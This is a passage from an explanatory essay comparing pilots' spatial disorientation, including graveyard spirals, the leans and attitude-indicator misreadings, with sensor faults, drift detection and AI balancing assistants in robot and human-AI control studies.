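At 0.2 g, which an aircraft might reach on take-off, the false sensation of nose-up tilt is 11 degrees. Pushing the nose down to stop the imaginary climb can strengthen the sensation, leading the pilot to push further. In February 2019, a Boeing 767 descending towards Houston went into a steep dive after the first officer accidentally selected the mode for an aborted landing and then pushed the nose down. According to SKYbrary's summary, this illusion may have influenced him.

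An inertial unit with a wrong estimate of "down" makes the opposite mistake and counts gravity as acceleration.

### Recognised and unrecognised disorientation

A pilot with unrecognised (Type I) disorientation does not know that their sense of attitude or motion is wrong. A pilot with recognised (Type II) disorientation knows this but still has the false sensation. Pilots entering a graveyard spiral usually have Type I, while a pilot who has the leans and is watching a working instrument may well recognise the disorientation.

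Unrecognised disorientation resembles a fault that triggers no warning. Recognised disorientation is only partly like a fault that does trigger one, because the false sensation continues and the pilot has to fly correctly despite it. Pilots who know that something is wrong may also not know enough to choose the right action. The crew of Air France 447, for example, knew that the autopilot had disconnected but not why.

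### How quickly untrained pilots lose control

Bryan and colleagues measured how long pilots without instrument training could fly with no outside view. Twenty volunteers aged 19 to 60 each flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a single-engine light aircraft, with an instructor beside them. Amber windows and blue goggles together blocked the outside view but left the instruments visible. The instructor timed each pilot until the aircraft stalled, banked more than 45 degrees, exceeded its normal fast cruising speed, or clearly lost height or direction for a prolonged period.

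Nineteen of the twenty pilots went into a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up almost to a stall. They lost control after 178 seconds on average. Seven lost control within 65 seconds, two of them in 20 seconds, and one lasted eight minutes.

Bryan and colleagues made the test hard on purpose. They covered the artificial horizon, loaded the aircraft with its centre of gravity as far back as allowed, and chose a model that none of the volunteers had flown solo. The 178-second figure is therefore not a general survival time in cloud. But the pilots did have a turn indicator, which would have shown the turn that began the spiral, and they did not use it well enough to stay level.

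Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents*, found that disorientation featured in 367 of the 4,944 fatal accidents in US general aviation (mostly private flying) from 2003 to 2021, or 7.4%. This was lower than in earlier analyses, which gave 15.6% for 1970 to 1975 and 13.2% for 1976 to 1992, but the share tended to rise over the latest period and was 12.8% in 2021.

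Of the accidents involving disorientation, 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of all general aviation accidents. The 94% figure leaves out disoriented pilots who recovered, because they had no accident to report, so it isn't the share of disoriented pilots who die. Investigators also often have to infer disorientation from the flight path because the pilot died.

In 161 of the 367 accidents, a pilot who intended to navigate by looking outside flew into cloud or similar conditions, and 127 of those pilots had no instrument rating. Airline pilots have instrument training but can still become disoriented. Van den Hoed and colleagues cite an estimate that disorientation contributed to 12% of loss-of-control accidents and to 24% of all deaths in airline operations between 1996 and 2010.

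### Instruments as a trained fallback

Pilots learn to act on what their instruments show, regardless of what they feel. The main instrument is the attitude indicator, or artificial horizon, which shows how far the aircraft is banked and whether its nose is up or down. Pilots scan it together with the speed, height and heading displays. SKYbrary gives relying on the instruments as the remedy for every form of disorientation. With two pilots on board, the one who is monitoring should also speak up, and take control if the other does not respond at once.

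Bryan and colleagues taught their volunteers a much simpler fallback, meant only to get them out of a cloud they had entered. The pilot lets go of the control column, lowers the wheels, reduces power, and moves the trim and power controls to marked positions. The pilot then uses only the rudder pedals, first to keep the turn needle centred and later to make a gentle turn back. The course averaged about two hours of simulated instrument flying. In the final test, the volunteers succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts. In the failed attempt, the pilot forgot to reset the power and was about 100 feet above the ground when the instructor pointed out the mistake.

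This procedure is much like a Simplex backup. It gives up most of what the aircraft can do and relies on the aircraft's natural tendency to settle at a steady speed. Bryan and colleagues considered letting go the hardest step psychologically. When later invited to try their own ideas, two of the volunteers kept their hands on the column to try to smooth out the nose's rise and fall, but their corrections came at the wrong moments and made the swings larger.

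Training does not remove the illusions. According to SKYbrary, they come from a balance system that is working properly and that people have learned to trust throughout their lives. The experiment by van den Hoed and colleagues suggests that a false sensation can also change how a pilot reads the instrument.

Eighteen airline pilots did a distracting task in a moving simulator. The simulator tilted by 3.5 degrees over a minute, too slowly to feel. The displays then went dark, and after half a minute the simulator rolled back to level in two seconds, fast enough to feel. When the attitude indicator came back on, the pilots had to roll to wings level immediately. The table shows how often they first rolled the wrong way.

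| Felt roll | Attitude indicator | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30-degree bank | 6.9% |
| Yes | 30-degree bank in the opposite direction | 19.4% |
| Yes | Wings level | 0% |

The pilots seem to have looked at the display and misread it, because they made no errors in the last condition, where acting on the feeling alone would also have led to errors. Some had not consciously noticed the roll that misled them. Experience made no measurable difference, although one group averaged about 2,300 flying hours and the other about 17,000. Practice with the illusion may have helped, since seven of the 18 pilots made an error the first time they saw the conflicting display and none did the fourth time.

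The pilots corrected their errors quickly, and the instruction to respond at once probably caused some of the errors. The felt roll had also matched the display in most runs, which encouraged the pilots to expect a match.

The design of the attitude indicator may add to the confusion. On the usual type, the aircraft symbol stays still and the horizon line moves, so a pilot in a hurry may try to steer the line. Van den Hoed and colleagues cite earlier experiments without misleading motion. In these, pilots rolled the wrong way 4.5% to 8.7% of the time with the usual type and 1.5% to 4.9% of the time when the aircraft symbol moved instead.

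The instruments that pilots use to stay oriented can also fail. In 2000 the left-hand attitude indicator of a Cessna 335 stopped working over Missouri, and the pilot kept turning his head to read the one on the right. Moving the head during a turn stimulates the balance canals of the inner ear in a new direction, which can feel like tumbling. The pilot became disoriented and the aircraft crashed.

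### Balancing without a sense of upright

Researchers at Brandeis University have studied disorientation with a real version of the balancing machine. A blindfolded person sits strapped into a multi-axis rotation system (MARS), a motorised device programmed to fall over like an upside-down pendulum, and tries to keep it balanced with a joystick. The angle $\theta$ from the balance point follows

$$\ddot\theta = k\sin\theta, \qquad k = 600 \text{ degrees per second squared}.$$

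Without correction, an error of one degree grows to 60 degrees in about a second and a half. At 60 degrees the trial counts as a crash, and the device resets.

When the person sits upright, they can feel from gravity which way they are leaning. In the disorienting version, the person lies on their back and the device rolls them in a horizontal plane. Gravity then pulls on them the same way at every angle, so they can feel that they are moving but not what angle they are at.

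*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier experiments. Every participant drifted away from the balance point, crashes were frequent, and practice brought little improvement. *Vibrotactile feedback as a countermeasure for spatial disorientation* (Vimal, Panic and colleagues, 2023) reports the same lack of learning in people who had balanced upright the day before.

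About 90% of the participants reported feeling disoriented, so their condition was closer to recognised disorientation. It shows that recognition does not restore control if there is no reference to turn to, since people may know that they are disoriented without knowing which way they have drifted.

A small change to the balancing machine shows how such drift could arise. Suppose the controller can sense only changes in the lean $x_t$, and estimates the lean by adding them up with a memory that fades. With steps of one second and a time constant of 15 seconds,

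$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t - 0.6\,o_t, \qquad o_{t+1} = 0.94\,o_t + (x_{t+1} - x_t).$$

If both the lean and the estimate $o_t$ start at 0.1, the machine comes within about 0.014 of upright in a few steps and looks stable. The lean then grows by about 1% a step, doubling roughly every minute. The estimate is about 15% of the true lean, so it is 0.15 when the machine falls, at a lean of 1 after about 420 steps. A stronger correction slows the drift but cannot stop it, because the fading memory loses any steady lean.

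People in the MARS fail much faster than this, so a fading memory is at best part of the explanation. *The Importance of Being in Touch* notes that people in a rotating chair can usually judge quite accurately how far they have been turned. Yet when participants had to balance the MARS about a vertical axis, where gravity gives no clue, they drifted in cycles and could not sense the balance point, although they could sense it when the axis was horizontal. The ability to add up motion therefore seems to break down during active balancing.

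Balancing in two directions at once is harder still. *Super-additive multi-dimensional self-balancing deficit* reports that performance drops far more than earlier work on other skills would suggest. The movements stayed within the known limits of the ear and the hand, so the paper attributes the drop to processing in the brain. This could matter in flight, where pilots have to control roll and pitch together.

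Vimal and colleagues also tested small vibrating devices on the skin as a substitute reference for the body's orientation. *The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust when balancing* extends the work to other simulated gravity levels.

### Assistants with better readings

An AI assistant could be another such reference. Mannan and colleagues used MARS recordings from 34 people to train models that imitated pilots of different skill levels, and tried possible assistants on these models. They then tested the five best assistants with 20 people.

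Instead of riding in the MARS, people balanced a rolling disc of dots on a screen that followed the same physics. Half of the dots jumped at random from frame to frame, which let people see the motion but hid how far the disc had tilted. When a crash seemed likely or the tilt became too large, the assistant displayed an arrow to suggest which way to push the joystick. Three of the assistants had trained by reinforcement learning and two by imitating people.

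In the first session, the reinforcement-learning assistants reduced crashes more than the imitators did. Mannan and colleagues then retrained all five assistants on moments when a person and an assistant had pushed in opposite directions. In the second session, a week later, the reinforcement-learning assistants often did no better than the imitators, or did worse.

People trusted the reinforcement-learning assistants less than the imitators. Before retraining, 1 of the 12 people who used a reinforcement-learning assistant in the second session reported high or complete trust, compared with 4 of the 8 who used an imitator. With so few people, chance could explain the difference. The reinforcement-learning assistants' suggestions may have seemed wrong because they often called for long, continuous pushes, whereas skilled people make small, intermittent ones.

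How much people trusted an assistant did not match how often they followed it. Mannan and colleagues estimated that people followed the two most-followed reinforcement-learning assistants 53% and 51% of the time, and the least-followed imitator 32%. The estimate counts any push in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds. Since there are only two directions, some of these pushes would have happened without the suggestion.

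The overall benefit is also uncertain. Mannan and colleagues combined several measures into one score and found no significant difference between people's solo and assisted attempts in the second session. They take this as a sign that practice had not distorted the results, but it also means the assistants did not measurably improve that score.

The assistants received the exact angle and speed, while the people had degraded information. The study therefore tests advice from an independent reference. It provides no evidence that a neural network would balance better than a person if both had the same poor information.

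*Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2025) describes a later system in which an assistant first helps a person, and the person then corrects the assistant, which retrains in about 30 seconds. In the paper's one example, the person swung less with assistance, but this was a demonstration, not a controlled trial.

An assistant with exact readings may learn a disoriented person's mistakes, because the person corrects it while looking at the degraded picture. A result in Mannan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks*, fits this concern. Mutual learning improved some measures for both people and AI and made the AI's actions more intuitive, but sometimes reduced the AI's performance. The thesis also adds a navigation task in a flight simulator. People preferred assistants that behaved more like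 humans, and they trusted intuitive, unobtrusive help even when it did not improve their performance. A person's trust in a reference is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

### Where the comparison holds

A machine does not need feelings to be deceived. In *Virtual Reality for Robots* (2020), Suomalainen, Nilles and LaValle apply the principles of virtual reality to robots. A simulator drives devices that stimulate a robot's sensors, so that the robot receives readings from a world that is not there. In simple notation, let $h(x,u)$ be the reading in the real state $x$ when the devices produce the stimulus $u$, and $h(x')$ the reading in an imagined state $x'$. The deception works for as long as

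$$h(x,u) = h(x').$$

This is close to the earlier condition for an undetectable fault, in which two histories give the same readings. A pilot without instruments faces something similar in a steady, well-flown turn, because once the semicircular canals have settled, the inner ear's readings are nearly the same as in level flight.

Detection thresholds are a looser parallel. Pilots cannot feel a roll that is slow enough, and the detectors in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* missed drift that was slow enough. The two limits come from separate experiments and have different causes. The inner ear's threshold is biological, whereas an engineer can lower a monitor's threshold, though this causes more false alarms, or make the monitor add up small differences over time.

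A monitor can adapt to a steady signal as the canals do, although cameras and gyroscopes normally do not. The alarm rule in Domberg and Schildbach's follow-up compares each residual with its recent average. If a fault adds a constant amount to the residual, the average soon includes it and the alarm stops. When the sensor recovers, the drop in the residual could set off the alarm again, much as a pilot who stops turning feels a turn the other way. This follows from the rule, but Domberg and Schildbach did not test it.

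Conflict between senses is the parallel with the most direct evidence from machines. Suh and colleagues showed that π0.5 relied almost entirely on its wrist camera near the target, even when the scene camera showed something different. A pilot with the leans also has a compelling source of information that disagrees with the correct one. Training can change how much pilots and machines rely on each source. The pilots in van den Hoed and colleagues' study stopped making errors after a few exposures, and the walking robot's learned gate could shift reliance from its terrain map to its joints. But these experiments used different tasks and measures, so they do not show a common mechanism.

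Trust in a reference is harder to compare, because the balancing studies measured people's trust in an AI, not a controller's use of a second sensor. A network may give an input too little weight, but this results from its training, and engineers can measure it by changing the input and recording how the action changes.

### Where it breaks down

When pilots become disoriented, their inner ear is usually working normally but responding to motions that are rare on the ground. The equivalent for a controller is an out-of-distribution input to a healthy sensor, rather than a sensor fault such as a frozen camera or a biased gyroscope.

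The human illusions are also predictable. Everyone's semicircular canals work in much the same way, so an instructor can tell pilots which manoeuvres will mislead them and in which direction. Faults in a machine need not follow a common pattern, and two policies trained on similar tasks may respond differently to the same fault. Training on one fault may help with another, as when training π0.5 on black images improved its performance with frozen ones, but designers can't use biology to choose which faults to train on.

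Another difference is that a disoriented pilot has to act against a sensation that persists after they know it is false. Bryan and colleagues' volunteers found it hard to let go of the controls, possibly for a related reason. A learned controller has no such sensation. It can assign a high probability to a wrong action, but that number affects the machine only in ways its designers chose, and no reluctance has to be overcome to switch to another controller.

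This makes it possible to build a check against an independent reference into the system. A pilot has to remember to look at the attitude indicator, read it correctly and act on it, but a Simplex checker can compare a camera's estimate with an independent sensor's reading at every step, without anyone having to trust either one. The independent reading should go directly to the checker, because a policy that receives it as another input may learn to ignore it.

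However, a reference can be wrong even when it is wired into the system. On the A321 from Bilbao, the computers rejected the data unit of the only angle-of-attack sensor that still worked.
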